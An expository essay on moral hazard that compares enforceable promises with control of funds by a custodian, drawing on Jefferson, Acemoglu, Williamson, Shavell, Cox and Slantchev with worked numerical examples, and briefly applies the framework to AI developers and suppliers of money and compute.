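# Separating control of funds or compute from the party whose incentives must be constrained

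## Moral hazard, promises and control of resources

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when others bear part of the losses. The term comes from insurance, where a householder with fire cover might smoke in bed or leave the smoke alarm without a battery. English insurers used it widely by the late nineteenth century, when it carried a hint of fraud. Economists dropped that implication when they took up the term in the 1960s, since an honest person will also take too much risk if the arrangement rewards it.

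An insurer can manage much of its moral hazard by contract. A deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the customer, a co-payment leaves a share of it, and a court will enforce both. Moral hazard is harder to manage when the party taking the risk is powerful, such as a king, a government, or a firm so large that its failure harms people who never dealt with it. Some institutions rely on an enforceable promise from this powerful party, the *actor*. The actor keeps the resources, but a court, creditor or other outside party penalizes it if it breaks the promise. Other institutions rely on *resource control*, the power to decide whether, when and for what purpose resources become available. They give that power to a second body, the *custodian*, which holds, grants or can withhold what the actor needs. For example, a legislature is a custodian when it votes on a government's taxes.

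### A gamble with other people's money

Suppose a project costs 40 and pays 100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise pays nothing. It returns 10 on average, for an expected loss of 30, so a person spending their own money would normally decline it. If the actor keeps the prize while other people supply the 40, the actor expects to gain 10 and stands to lose nothing, while the people who pay lose 40 whatever happens. The actor therefore has an incentive to take on this project, and a second one like it.

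If the actor pays a share *s* of the 40, its average gain is 10 − 40*s*, so it wants the project only if *s* is below one quarter. It still wants the project if it puts up 5 of the 40, but not if it puts up 15. An insurer's deductible works the same way. The right share depends on the gamble, however. With a prize of 300 at the same odds, the project still loses 10 on average, but the actor wants it until its share reaches three quarters. A rule that sets the share at one half therefore stops the first project but not the second.

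The problem in ordinary insurance is mostly that the company can't watch its customers. If it could, it would refuse to cover the ones who smoke in bed. In this gamble, nothing is hidden. The project may go ahead even if everyone knows the odds, because the people who will bear the losses can't stop it.

A government can borrow money that people not yet born will have to repay. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), the American statesman Thomas Jefferson imagined the French king Louis XV and his contemporaries borrowing from the bankers of Genoa at no interest for nineteen years, then 12.5 per cent a year for ever. The borrowers would spend the money on food and drink, and their successors would pay the interest. Jefferson took the nineteen years from the mortality tables of the naturalist Buffon, which implied that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead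 in about eighteen years and eight months. He proposed that a constitution should void any debt still unpaid after that term. Lenders would then be more careful, governments would be able to borrow less, and the shortage of credit would restrain them from war. The proposal limits the supply of money and does not rely on whoever spends it to behave better. However, Jefferson also argued in the letter that constitutions and laws lapse after nineteen years, so the limit on debt would presumably lapse with them.

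### The commitment problem

The bad project costs its payers 40 and is worth only 10 to the actor, so both sides should gain if the payers give the actor 15 not to pursue it. This reasoning follows the Coase theorem, which says that when property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the efficient outcome by contract, whoever holds the rights at the start.

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2002) asked why powerful groups and the rest of society do not routinely strike such bargains. His answer is that contracts need an enforcer, which is usually the state, so a group that controls the state cannot sign a contract that will be enforced against it. In the example, the actor can take the 15 and then run the project anyway. The payers foresee this and offer nothing. This is called the commitment problem. An actor strong enough to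 act is often strong enough to break its word later, so it cannot make a binding promise even when it would profit from one.

The citizens' promises are unreliable too. A ruler might agree to give up power in return for a pension, but once the power is gone the citizens can stop paying, and the former ruler has no way to make them resume. Acemoglu attributes the shortage of remedies to this problem of unreliable promises on both sides. The problem also applies to resource control, because an actor asked to hand its resources to a custodian has to wonder how the custodian will treat it afterwards.

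Reputation can partly replace a court in enforcing promises. Rulers and citizens deal with one another year after year, so a ruler who seizes everything today can expect people to produce less tomorrow. In Acemoglu's model, this threat restrains the ruler only while current output is not too large. Above a certain size, seizing everything is worth more to the ruler than keeping the agreement. The ruler can levy lump-sum taxes, which don't discourage work or investment, yet the two sides may need taxes that do discourage investment, to keep the amount the ruler could seize small enough for the promise to hold. Reputation is therefore weakest when there is most to seize, and one way to make a promise more credible is to reduce the resources within the actor's control.

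Much of the economic history of government starts from the commitment problem. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced one king with another on new terms. They concluded that the new institutions let the government commit credibly to property rights, citing the capital markets as evidence. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) argued that markets thrive only if political institutions limit the state's ability to confiscate wealth, and he gave federalism much of the credit for such limits in England and the United States.

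Keeping promises to creditors does not remove moral hazard. A government may repay every loan on time and still fight foolish wars, if it repays out of taxes on people who had no say in the fighting. The taxpayers bear the loss, and a better record of repayment makes the next war easier to finance. Cox (2011), in *War, Moral Hazard, and Ministerial Responsibility*, therefore called the English kings' broken financial promises a symptom and moral hazard the underlying cause. Which of the two a reformer targets affects where the remedy must apply, because a government decides to gamble well before it defaults.

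### Two sequences of moves

Under a promise, events run in this order:

1. The actor gives its word and keeps the resources.
2. The actor decides whether to start the risky project.
3. Somebody observes what it did, or what came of it.
4. A court, creditor or other outside party decides whether to punish.

Under resource control the order is different:

1. The actor asks for the resources, usually for a stated purpose.
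2. The custodian grants or refuses the request.
3. If the custodian grants it, the actor can start the project. If not, the actor has nothing to start it with.

An actor under a promise decides whether to keep it by predicting whether anyone would notice a breach and whether the enforcer would then act. If it expects nobody to notice, or expects the enforcer to back down, the promise has no effect on what it does. Game theorists call a threat non-credible when the party making it would not want to carry it out when the time came.

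Suppose the actor in the gamble borrows the 40 and promises to repay it whatever happens. If the lender can enforce repayment, the actor expects 10 − 40, a loss of 30, and declines. But the project returns nothing nine times in ten. If the actor has no other assets, or is too powerful for anyone to seize them, it repays only when it wins. It then keeps 60 with probability 0.1, an average gain of 6, and goes ahead. The promise and the project are the same in both cases, so the actor's decision depends on whether the lender can collect after a failure.

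Resource control does not depend on collecting anything after a failure, because the controller can refuse the resources before any loss occurs. Jefferson had this in mind when he told Madison that the new American constitution had checked war by moving the power to start one from the executive to the legislature, "from those who are to spend to those who are to pay". Such a power is a *veto over entry*, which stops a risky undertaking before it begins rather than stopping a default afterwards.

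The custodian then has to judge the project before seeing any results. It also has to be the only source of the 40, because if the actor can get it elsewhere, a refusal only delays the actor and perhaps makes it pay more. Finally, the custodian has to want to refuse, which depends on its own gains and losses.

A custodian that bears the whole cost and receives none of the prize will turn down the bad project, but it will also turn down a project that costs 40 and pays 100 with probability 0.6, which is worth 20 on average and should go ahead. A custodian that bears a tenth of the cost and collects half of the prize has the opposite bias. On the bad project it pays 4 for an average return of 5, so it approves, and the second signature achieves nothing. A custodian that bears the same fraction of costs and gains, say three tenths of each, will approve the good project and refuse the bad one,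 provided it can tell which is which.

In practice, promises and control of resources are used together. A lender may release money in portions and withhold the next one if the borrower has broken a promise about the last. This is a penalty the lender can impose without going to court, but it stops working once the borrower has all the money it needs.

### Owning, vetoing and choosing the use

"Control" of a resource can mean at least three different powers. People often treat them as one, perhaps because a person with cash in their pocket has all of them.

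A party can own something without having any say over how it is used. A landlord who has let a warehouse for ten years still owns it but cannot choose what the tenant stores there, so long as the tenant keeps to the lease. An escrow agent holds a buyer's money until a sale completes. The agent does not own the money but can veto its use, because it cannot be released until the agent is satisfied that the conditions are met. A pension fund manager does not own the fund's money either, but chooses how to invest it.

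A veto gives the custodian less control than the power to choose how funds are used. Suppose the actor has two possible plans for the same funds. Compared with doing nothing, the first would leave the custodian 20 better off and the actor 5 better off, while the second would leave the custodian 1 better off and the actor 30. The actor proposes only the second plan. A custodian that can only approve or reject it will approve, because gaining 1 is better than gaining nothing. The veto protects the custodian from loss but doesn't get it the plan it would prefer. A custodian with the power to choose could insist on the first plan, but it would then be doing the actor's work, which would require the actor's knowledge and might expose it to some of the same temptations.

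Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote *The Federalist* to argue for ratifying the US Constitution. *The Federalist 58* (1788) observes that the House of Representatives "can not only refuse, but they alone can propose the supplies" on which the government would run. The House can therefore veto funding and also put its own bill forward first, leaving the other branches to respond. It doesn't own the revenue, and the executive still does most of the spending.

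Publius thought this power over the purse the most complete weapon that a constitution could give to the people's representatives. But he asked whether the House would dare to refuse funds, since its members also have an interest in keeping the government running and might yield first in a standoff. He answered that a smaller body, whose members hold more permanent and conspicuous positions, feels a standstill more keenly and will give way sooner. He cited the British House of Commons, which by his account had won every time it used a money bill against the other branches. This is thin evidence about the American Senate or president, since Publius was an advocate predicting how a government that did not yet exist would behave. His doubt about the House applies to any custodian. If a refusal would hurt the custodian as much as the actor, the actor has reason to test whether the custodian will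 really refuse.

A custodian may also have the legal right to refuse but lack the knowledge to use it. Economists describe this as a gap between formal and real authority.

### Money and compute

Companies that develop the most advanced AI systems are a modern example of the actor. Their owners and staff keep much of the gain from a successful model, while part of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on people with no shares in the company and no contract with it. These developers need very large amounts of money and *compute*, the specialised chips and data-centre time used to train and run AI models. They get much of both from other parties, such as investors, lenders and cloud companies, and each supplier is a possible custodian. Once an investor has paid money over, the developer can usually use it for another purpose. Rented compute is supplied by the hour from machines in a known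 building, so a supplier that still runs the machines can stop the work partway through, although it does not necessarily know what they are computing.

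## How enforceable promises restrain an actor, and when they fail

An actor deciding whether to break a promise weighs what it would gain against what it expects to lose. Let *G* be its gain from the breach, *p* the chance that somebody detects the breach and punishes it, *F* the penalty, and *W* the most that the actor can lose. An actor that cares only about its average gain keeps the promise when

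*p* × min(*F*, *W*) ≥ *G*

Here min(*F*, *W*) means the smaller of the two, because an actor cannot lose more than it has.

Suppose an actor gains 10 by breaking a promise and has a one-half chance of being punished with a penalty of 30. An actor that can pay the full penalty expects to lose 15, so it keeps the promise. An actor with only 12 to lose expects to lose 6, so it breaks the promise, and doubling the penalty would not change that. Raising the chance of punishment above five in six would deter it, but if it had less than 10 to lose, even certain punishment would not.

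The condition has to hold when the temptation arises, which may be years after the actor made the promise. If the gain from breach has grown to 16 by then, even the wealthy actor will break it, despite having made it sincerely.

### Courts and reputation

Thomas Hobbes thought words too weak to hold people to their covenants without a coercive power behind them. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985), which reworks Williamson's 1983 article on credible commitments, argues that businesses mostly manage their contracts themselves and keep the courts as a last resort. Many lawyers and economists had assumed instead that courts enforce promises cheaply and well. Williamson quotes a thirty-two-year coal contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company, in which the parties admitted that their agreement might have omissions and defects. If either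 side suffered hardship, such as a contract price more than 10 per cent away from the market price, they had sixty days to agree on a remedy before the matter went to arbitration.

Without a court or an arbitrator, the injured party can still stop dealing with the actor. The economist Lester Telser called an agreement self-enforcing if ending it is the only recourse against a breach. The penalty is the value of the future dealings the actor would lose. If these are worth 3 a year to the actor, starting next year, and it values each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's, they are worth 27 today, which outweighs a gain of 10 from a breach.

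The sum shrinks quickly if the actor becomes impatient. If the discount factor falls from nine tenths to one half, the same dealings are worth only 3. North and Weingast described this happening to rulers. A ruler who might not survive a war cares less about being able to borrow in later years, and many rulers broke their agreements under the strain of paying for major wars.

Reputation also becomes a weaker restraint when the actor finds another partner. If a second lender appears, so that the first is worth only 1 a year to the actor, the loss falls from 27 to 9 and the promise fails. North and Weingast report that medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts, but that several large repudiations followed the arrival of a more plentiful source of funds. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants began operating on a larger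 scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. North and Weingast concluded that rulers needed institutions to support their reputations, such as those England adopted after 1688.

A promise can also fail when the parties know which transaction will be their last. In that transaction the actor has no future business to lose, so it will break its promise if it gains by doing so. Its partner foresees this and expects nothing from the last transaction, so the actor has no reason to keep its promise in the one before. In Telser's model the same reasoning applies to every earlier transaction, so the agreement works only if nobody knows when the dealings will end.

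### Hostages and collateral

An actor can back a promise with collateral or a bond, a sum it forfeits if it breaks its word. Rulers once secured treaties in a similar way, by handing over relatives. The holder already has something the actor wants back, so it does not have to find the actor's assets or sue for them.

Williamson used a model of a buyer and a supplier to show why an actor might willingly offer a hostage. In an example that fits his equations, the supplier spends 10 on equipment that is useless for any other customer, and later 30 to make the product. The product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the buyer may cancel after learning it. If cancelling is free, the supplier has to charge 50 to break even, since it sells only half the time. The buyer therefore cancels whenever the product is worth less than 50 to it, even though making the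 product would cost only 30 more.

If the buyer posts a bond of 10, which it forfeits to the supplier by cancelling, the supplier can break even at a price of 40. The buyer then accepts any product worth more than 30. For example, paying 40 for a product worth 35 loses 5, while cancelling loses 10. The buyer's average gain rises from 12.5 to 14.5. The bond makes the buyer's promise credible, and the buyer receives the whole benefit as a lower price.

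The holder of a hostage may be tempted to keep it. Williamson described suppliers who withhold information or exploit a technicality so that the buyer appears to be in breach. A supplier might also claim to have spent 10 on equipment when it spent much less. Williamson advises a king who loves two daughters equally, and must give one as a hostage, to send the "ugly" one, because he would hate to lose her just as much but the holder has less reason to keep her. In the supply example, however, if the bond were worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to the supplier, the price would rise to about 45.5 and the buyer's average gain would fall to 10.8, which is less than it would gain by posting no bond. Two firms can avoid some of these problems by each investing in equipment that is useful only for their joint business, so that both lose if it ends. They can also ask a third party to hold the deposit.

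The condition must also account for the risk that an actor loses its hostage despite keeping its promise. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argued that a threat between states works only with a credible assurance that the target will not be punished if it complies. If the actor faces a chance *q* of punishment even when it complies, keeping its promise lowers the chance of punishment by only *p* − *q*, and the left side of the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × min(*F*, *W*). With *p* at 0.5, *q* at 0.2 and a penalty of 30, keeping the promise saves the actor an expected 9, which is less than the 10 it gains by breaking it.

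### An actor that cannot pay

Courts cannot collect money that the actor does not have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that might cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability as if it created only $30,000. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility counts only the $100 million it could lose. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk and spend too little on running it safely.

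Suppose an accident would do 100 of harm, and precautions costing the actor 4 would cut the chance of it from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The precautions prevent 5 of harm on average, so the actor should take them. Under strict liability, the actor pays for any accident it causes, but only up to the value of its assets. An actor with assets of 30 therefore saves only 1.5 on average by taking the precautions, and it will not take them unless its assets exceed 80. Under a negligence rule, the actor pays only if it was careless, so the precautions remove all of its expected liability instead of half. An actor with assets above 40 will then take them, but one with assets of 30 still will not.

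Shavell found the negligence rule better in this respect, but he treated precautions as effort that did not reduce the assets available to victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* found that strict liability leads to greater care if precautions cost money. The choice of rule therefore depends on the kind of precaution, and neither helps much when the actor's assets are tiny compared with the harm.

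A government can require an actor, such as a utility planning a nuclear plant, to buy liability insurance. The premium then covers the whole expected harm, so the utility will build the plant only if it is worth the risk. The utility also has reason to pay for inspections and staff training if the insurer can observe them and sets the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot observe them, a utility worth $200 million with a billion-dollar policy may take less care than it would with no insurance, because its own $200 million is no longer at stake.

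Another remedy is to let only wealthy firms take part. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such rules may exclude parties who should take part. In an earlier article, he gives the example of a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would shut out an owner willing and able to pay the $100,000. Courts can also hold a parent company or shareholders liable, which helps if they have assets of their own and some control over the actor. Prison adds a loss that does not depend on wealth, but it is expensive for society to impose.

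An actor that hides its breach presents a different problem from one that has no money. Earlier writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed to separate them. In the condition, a disappearing defendant has a low *p* (probability of detection) and a judgment-proof one has a low *W* (wealth). A larger fine can make up for poor detection as long as the actor can pay it, so limited wealth matters more when detection is poor. Suppose an actor with assets of 60 can gain 10 from a breach. A fine of 20 is enough if the enforcer catches half of all breaches, but if it catches only one in ten, the fine must be 100, which the actor cannot pay.

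### Terms that a court cannot check

In theory, a contract could state what each party must do in every circumstance, with a penalty high enough to make everyone comply. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* gives two reasons why this is often impossible. A party's actions may be hidden from everyone else, or the parties may be unable to describe the relevant facts and prove them to a court. Economists call information *observable* if the parties have it and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to an outsider. Rubinstein and Wolinsky traced this distinction to a 1986 article by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart.

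A utility might promise to train its operators well. Its engineers and insurer may know that the training is poor, but a judge would need a standard to measure it by. The contract could instead require forty hours of training for each operator. A court could check the hours, but the utility could still meet the requirement with poor training. Since the chance of being punished for poor training is close to zero, a larger fine achieves little. An AI developer's pledge to test its models "thoroughly" has the same weakness.

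Parties who cannot specify the right decision in a contract can still specify who will make it. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, defined a decision right as the right to choose from an allowed set of decisions. It is usually easier to prove who had the right to decide than to prove that the decision was good. Hart recalled in his Nobel lecture that he began studying control by asking why one firm would ever buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead.

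Economic theory is less helpful about where contracts stop working. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* noted that most research on the subject assumes the limits of contracts rather than deriving them, citing the costs of writing and enforcing terms. The coal contract is better evidence that the limits exist, because its drafters planned for terms they might have left out.

### Harm that punishment cannot repair

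A borrower who repays late can make up for it with interest, but no payment restores a person who died in an accident. An enforceable promise can still restrain an actor from causing irreversible harm if the actor expects to lose more than it would gain. But because the penalty cannot compensate the victims, the promise protects them only if it deters the actor beforehand.

Deterrence is also harder when the harm is very large. The damage may far exceed the actor's assets, or it may destroy the court or creditor that was supposed to punish the actor. Even if the enforcer survives, it may see little point in an expensive punishment that cannot undo the loss. An actor that foresees this is less deterred.

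An enforcer can learn from small, frequent breaches. If too many drivers speed, for example, the government can raise the fine. But if the first breach is a catastrophe, the enforcer learns too late that the penalty was too low. The risk of a breach also grows with the number of actors. If twenty firms each have an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking the same promise, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 64 per cent.

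### When both sides let the breach pass

An enforcer may be able to punish a breach but choose not to. Say the actor owes a penalty of 30, but paying it would force the actor to close, which would cost the enforcer 40 in lost business. The actor offers 5 to settle, and the enforcer is better off accepting. If the actor expects this settlement before it acts, it treats the penalty as 5 rather than 30. With an even chance of detection, it expects to lose 2.5, so it breaks the promise if doing so would gain it 10.

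Renegotiation can be useful, and the coal contract allowed for it because no one could predict thirty-two years of coal prices. A lender that waives its own repayment gives up its own money, but renegotiation is more dangerous when the promise protects people who are not part of the negotiation. For example, a company might promise its bank that it will maintain a dam, then offer to pay a higher interest rate if the bank overlooks some missed repairs. The company and the bank both gain, while the people living below the dam bear the extra risk.

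Rubinstein and Wolinsky studied "renegotiation-proof" contracts, which the parties would not later want to rewrite. An enforcer can also limit its own freedom to compromise. *Credibility*, a course outline that follows Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff's book *Thinking Strategically*, lists ways to do this, including cutting off communication and appointing an agent with a fixed mandate. An enforcer that deals with many actors may refuse to settle even without these measures, since leniency towards one would encourage the rest.

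### What promises do well

A promise leaves the decision with the actor, which often knows more about the project than any supervisor would. An actor that must repay a loan whatever happens, and has the assets to do so, will turn down a bad project and take a good one, even when the lender cannot tell them apart. A custodian that bears a project's costs but does not share in its gains would refuse both.

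Promises also take little work to enforce when actors keep them. Nobody has to approve each decision, and the enforcer rarely has to collect a penalty that deters breaches. Somebody must still look for breaches, but occasional checks may be enough. If an actor gains 10 from a breach and the penalty is 30, the enforcer needs to catch only one breach in three.

Taking control from the actor can weaken its incentive to do good work. Williamson argued that this regularly happens when a firm buys a supplier and the supplier's owner becomes an employee. The buyer may promise to reward innovation as the market did, but that promise is hard to enforce too. He thought the problem was especially severe where innovation mattered most.

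A promise is enough to restrain an actor when others can detect and prove a breach, the actor can pay a penalty larger than its gain, money can repair the damage, and the enforcer wants to collect. A bank loan to a solvent company usually meets these requirements. The contract sets the repayment date, the bank's records show whether the money arrived, and the bank wants its money back. The same company's promise to neighbours that it will run a chemical plant safely is much weaker, because an explosion could cost more than the company is worth and courts can't easily judge its daily maintenance.

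## A model of a ruler who fights wars with other people's money

Cox modelled a king who borrows to pay for a war, and compared the wars this king would choose with the wars that would benefit his country. The war costs *c*. The king loses it with probability *q* and gains nothing, or wins it and gains a prize worth *V*. The nation as a whole, which includes the king and his lenders, therefore gains (1 − *q*)*V* − *c* on average. This is positive when *q* is below a threshold *T*:

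*T* = (*V* − *c*)/*V*

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the war costs 40, so that *T* is 0.60. If the king is equally likely to win or lose, the average prize is 50 and the nation gains 10 on average. If the chance of defeat is 0.9, the average prize is 10 and the nation loses 30 on average.

The king receives the prize, but the 40 comes from lenders, so his decision depends on how much he must repay and whether he must repay it after a defeat.

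### A loan the king repays only after victory

A defeated king may have lost the territory, tax revenue or throne he needed to repay a war loan. Cox therefore treated the loan as *debt-plus-insurance*, in which the king repays the lenders with interest if he wins and owes nothing if he loses. The lenders also insure him against defeat, and part of the interest is his premium.

This view of government debt comes from an earlier paper, Grossman and Van Huyck's *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, which starts from three historical patterns. Governments tend to default when something has identifiably gone wrong, usually still repay part of the debt, and can usually borrow again soon afterwards. These patterns make sense if both sides understood from the start that repayment would depend on events, but they would be odd if lenders saw every default as a betrayal.

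Lenders who are free to refuse will charge for the risk of defeat. Suppose they could earn a safe rate *i*₀ elsewhere. They receive 1 + *i* for each unit they lend, but only with probability 1 − *q*, so they break even when (1 − *q*)(1 + *i*) = 1 + *i*₀. Solving for the interest rate gives:

*i*(*q*) = (*i*₀ + *q*)/(1 − *q*)

If the safe interest rate is 5 per cent and the chance of defeat is 0.3, the lenders charge 50 per cent, and the king owes 60 if he wins. If the chance of defeat is 0.5, they charge 110 per cent and he owes 84. If it is 0.9, they charge 950 per cent and he owes 420, which is more than the prize of 100, so he has no reason to fight.

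The king's average gain is (1 − *q*)*V* − *c*(1 + *i*₀), or 100(1 − *q*) − 42 in the example, and he fights when *q* is below 0.58. The nation's threshold is higher, at 0.60, because the king counts the 2 of ordinary interest as a cost, while for the nation it is only a payment from one member to another. If the lenders could have earned 5 per cent by investing the money productively elsewhere, the nation's threshold would also be 0.58.

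The king pays nothing after a defeat, but lenders charge him for the risk in advance through the interest rate, so he chooses almost the same wars as the nation would.

### Loans that lenders cannot refuse

Some rulers forced their subjects to lend. *Borrowed Power* (Slantchev 2012) describes forced loans as neither very common nor rare. Suppose the king can compel lenders to accept 5 per cent whatever the risk, and still owes nothing after a defeat. He gains 58 if he wins and loses nothing otherwise, so his average gain is 58(1 − *q*). This is positive at any *q* below 1, so he will fight any war he has some chance of winning.

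If the chance of defeat is 0.9, the king expects to gain 5.8. The lenders hand over 40 and expect to get back 4.2, so they expect to lose 35.8. Subtracting the king's gain from the lenders' loss gives the nation's expected loss of 30. Raising the compulsory rate would reduce the king's gain without changing his decision, unless he had to repay more than the whole prize.

Voluntary lenders can end up in a similar position if they misjudge the risk. Suppose the king describes a war with a 0.7 chance of victory, and they lend him 40 in return for 60 if he wins. Once he has the money, he could fight a different war that also costs 40, with a prize of 380 but only a 0.1 chance of victory. The nation would gain 30 on average from the first war and lose 2 on the second. The king prefers the second because he would keep 320 if he won, which gives him 32 on average, compared with 28 from the first.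 His lenders would then recover 6 on average instead of 42. The interest rate restrains the king only if the lenders know which war he will fight and can hold him to it.

### A promise to repay whatever happens

Now suppose the king makes a binding promise to repay whether he wins or loses. The lenders bear no risk, so they charge 5 per cent, and he always owes 42. His average gain is again 100(1 − *q*) − 42. If he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about this average, he stops at *q* = 0.58.

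In the earlier choice between two wars, the lenders would no longer need to know which war the king had in mind. A bound king expects to gain 28 from the war with the smaller prize and to lose 4 on the war with the prize of 380, so he chooses the first, which is better for the nation.

Here is what the king gains or loses under each arrangement when the chance of defeat is 0.3.

| Arrangement | After victory | After defeat | On average | He fights when *q* is below |
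|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary loan, repaid only after victory | +40 | 0 | +28 | 0.58 |
| Forced loan at 5 per cent, repaid only after victory | +58 | 0 | +40.6 | 1 |
| Loan at 5 per cent, repaid whatever happens | +58 | −42 | +28 | 0.58 |

The binding promise and the voluntary loan give the king the same average, but only the promise exposes him to a loss of 42. A risk-averse king, who would accept a lower average to avoid a large loss, may therefore turn down wars that the nation should fight. Suppose he counts each unit of loss as heavily as two units of gain. Under the promise, he fights only when 58(1 − *q*) exceeds 84*q*, which requires the chance of defeat, *q*, to be below about 0.41. He would refuse a war with a 50% chance of defeat, even though it would leave the nation 10 better off on average. With a voluntary loan he would fight that war, because he would keep 16 after a victory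 and lose nothing after a defeat.

A promise to repay no matter what happens is therefore no better than a voluntary loan if the lenders know the risk and can charge for it. In that case, the promise leaves a risk-neutral king's choices unchanged and makes a risk-averse king too cautious. It helps when lenders cannot refuse or cannot tell what the king will do with the money, because it lowers his threshold from 1 to 0.58. This is half the reason Cox found credibility valuable only where the hazards of insuring a king are severe.

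### A king who decides whether he has lost

The other half concerns what counts as a defeat. A war might end with a treaty that gives the king two of the three provinces he fought for. If he owes money only after a victory, he has reason to call this a defeat. Cox calls this problem *definitional hazard*. It arises when the insured party decides whether the event that releases it from its duty has occurred.

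Definitional hazard is distinct from the temptation to fight bad wars, because a king might choose his wars well and still deny that he had won them. A higher interest rate does not protect the lenders, since it increases what he saves by claiming defeat. Lenders who expect him to deny his victories will not lend at any interest rate, so he cannot pay for good wars. For instance, nobody would finance a war with a 0.2 chance of defeat, even though it would be worth 40 to the nation.

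If the king can force people to lend, definitional hazard makes him slightly more eager to fight. He keeps the whole prize after a victory, so when the chance of defeat is 0.9, he expects to gain 10 instead of 5.8.

Under a binding promise to repay whatever happens, the king owes the same amount whether or not he calls the war a defeat, and lending can resume. A severe definitional hazard can therefore justify the promise even if it leads a risk-averse king to turn down some good wars.

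The insurance might survive if lenders can judge the outcome for themselves. Grossman and Van Huyck distinguish excusable default from repudiation, which the circumstances do not justify. In their model a government sometimes defaults excusably but never repudiates, because a reputation for honesty is worth more to it than the money it would save. But lenders may have to limit how much they lend to prevent repudiation. A limit is more likely if the government cares little about the future, earns a low return on its investments or is not very averse to risk. A government that is less averse to risk has less use for the insurance it would lose along with its reputation.

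### Debt that makes peace expensive

Slantchev's model gives a reason to value a promise to repay even when lenders price the risk correctly. Cox's king can avoid debt by staying at peace, but in Slantchev's model two countries borrow and build armies before deciding whether to fight or settle their dispute. Each must repay its debt if it wins or if there is peace, and repudiates it if it loses.

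Suppose two equally strong countries are bargaining over territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 25 of it. Each has borrowed 30. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 75 and repaying its 30, and the loser repays nothing, so each expects 22.5 on average. To accept peace, each country must keep at least 22.5 after repaying its lenders, so each demands 52.5. The two demands add up to 105, more than the territory is worth, so no peace deal can satisfy both.

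If both countries had to repay even after a defeat, each would expect 37.5 − 30, or 7.5, from fighting. Each would then accept 37.5 of the territory, which leaves 25 to divide between them. Slantchev shows that such a deal always exists when the debt does not depend on the outcome.

Under his general condition, countries fight when the debt that defeat is expected to cancel exceeds what the war would destroy. The expected cancelled debt is the sum of each country's debt multiplied by its chance of losing. In the example, this is 15 + 15 = 30, which is more than the 25 that war would destroy, so the countries fight. They would have settled if neither had borrowed more than 25.

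A government might borrow this much even though it can foresee the war. A larger army improves its chance of winning and lets it demand better terms if the two sides settle instead. Slantchev found that two rich countries would not borrow at all. But a poorer country facing a rich one may borrow more than it could repay in peace, if it is neither very good nor very bad at turning money into military strength.

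He applies the same reasoning to countries already at war. In the First World War, the German finance secretary Karl Helfferich planned to pay off Germany's war debt with a massive indemnity from its defeated enemies, and his successor returned to the idea as late as 1917. Every loan therefore increased the sum Germany would have to demand in a settlement, and an undefeated enemy had no reason to pay it.

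Slantchev's result holds even if lenders charge extra for the risk of defeat, because the interest is already fixed when a country decides whether to fight. Cox's conclusion that a voluntary loan needs no binding promise therefore applies better to a king who has not yet borrowed than to one who already has an army and a debt. But the promise is also hardest to believe in Slantchev's setting, since a defeated country may have nothing left to repay with.

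### A king with little to lose

Cox's model can be extended to a king who makes a binding promise but cannot pay in full, and to a second body that can veto the war. Cox did not do the calculations for these two cases.

A king, like a firm, can be judgment-proof. Suppose he borrows at 5 per cent and promises to repay 42 whatever happens, but his lenders can take only 20 from him after a defeat. He gains 58 if he wins and loses 20 if he doesn't. If *q* is the chance of defeat, he fights when 58(1 − *q*) is greater than 20*q*, which means when *q* is below about 0.74. At a *q* of 0.7, he expects to gain 3.4, while the nation has an expected loss of 10.

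If the most he can lose is *L*, the threshold in this example is 58/(58 + *L*). It is 0.58 when he can lose the full 42, rises to 0.85 when he can lose only 10, and reaches 1 when he can lose nothing.

Voluntary lenders who know the king's assets would charge a higher rate to protect themselves. If the chance of defeat were 0.7, they would ask for a repayment of about 93 after a victory, to make up for the 22 they could not collect after a defeat. The king would then expect to lose 12, so he would decline the war. His limited assets lead him into bad wars only if the lenders cannot refuse him, underestimate the risk, or overestimate what they can recover.

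### A custodian with a share of the gains and costs

Suppose the king needs the consent of a custodian, which receives a share *a* of the prize and bears a share *b* of the cost. It expects to gain *a*(1 − *q*)*V* and to pay *bc*, so it consents when:

*q* < 1 − *bc*/(*aV*)

If the custodian's shares of the prize and the cost are equal, they cancel out, and it consents to war when the chance of defeat is at most 0.60, as the nation would want. If it receives 0.4 of the prize and bears 0.6 of the cost, the limit falls to 0.40. It then blocks a war with an even chance of defeat because it would receive 20 on average and pay 24, although the nation would gain 10 on average. With the shares reversed, the limit rises to about 0.73, and the custodian consents to some wars the nation would not want. If its share of the prize is no more than 0.4 times its share of the cost, it never consents, even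 when victory is certain.

*Political Bias and War*, by Jackson and Morelli, uses a similar ratio for the person who decides whether a country fights. The ratio, called political bias, is that person's share of the gains from war divided by their share of the costs. It is above 1 for an authoritarian leader who keeps much of the plunder, and may be below 1 for a democratic leader who would lose office after a defeat. In the model, the person's willingness to fight depends on the ratio, not on the size of the two shares. The same is true of the custodian, whose threshold is still 0.60 if it receives a hundredth of the prize and bears a hundredth of the cost.

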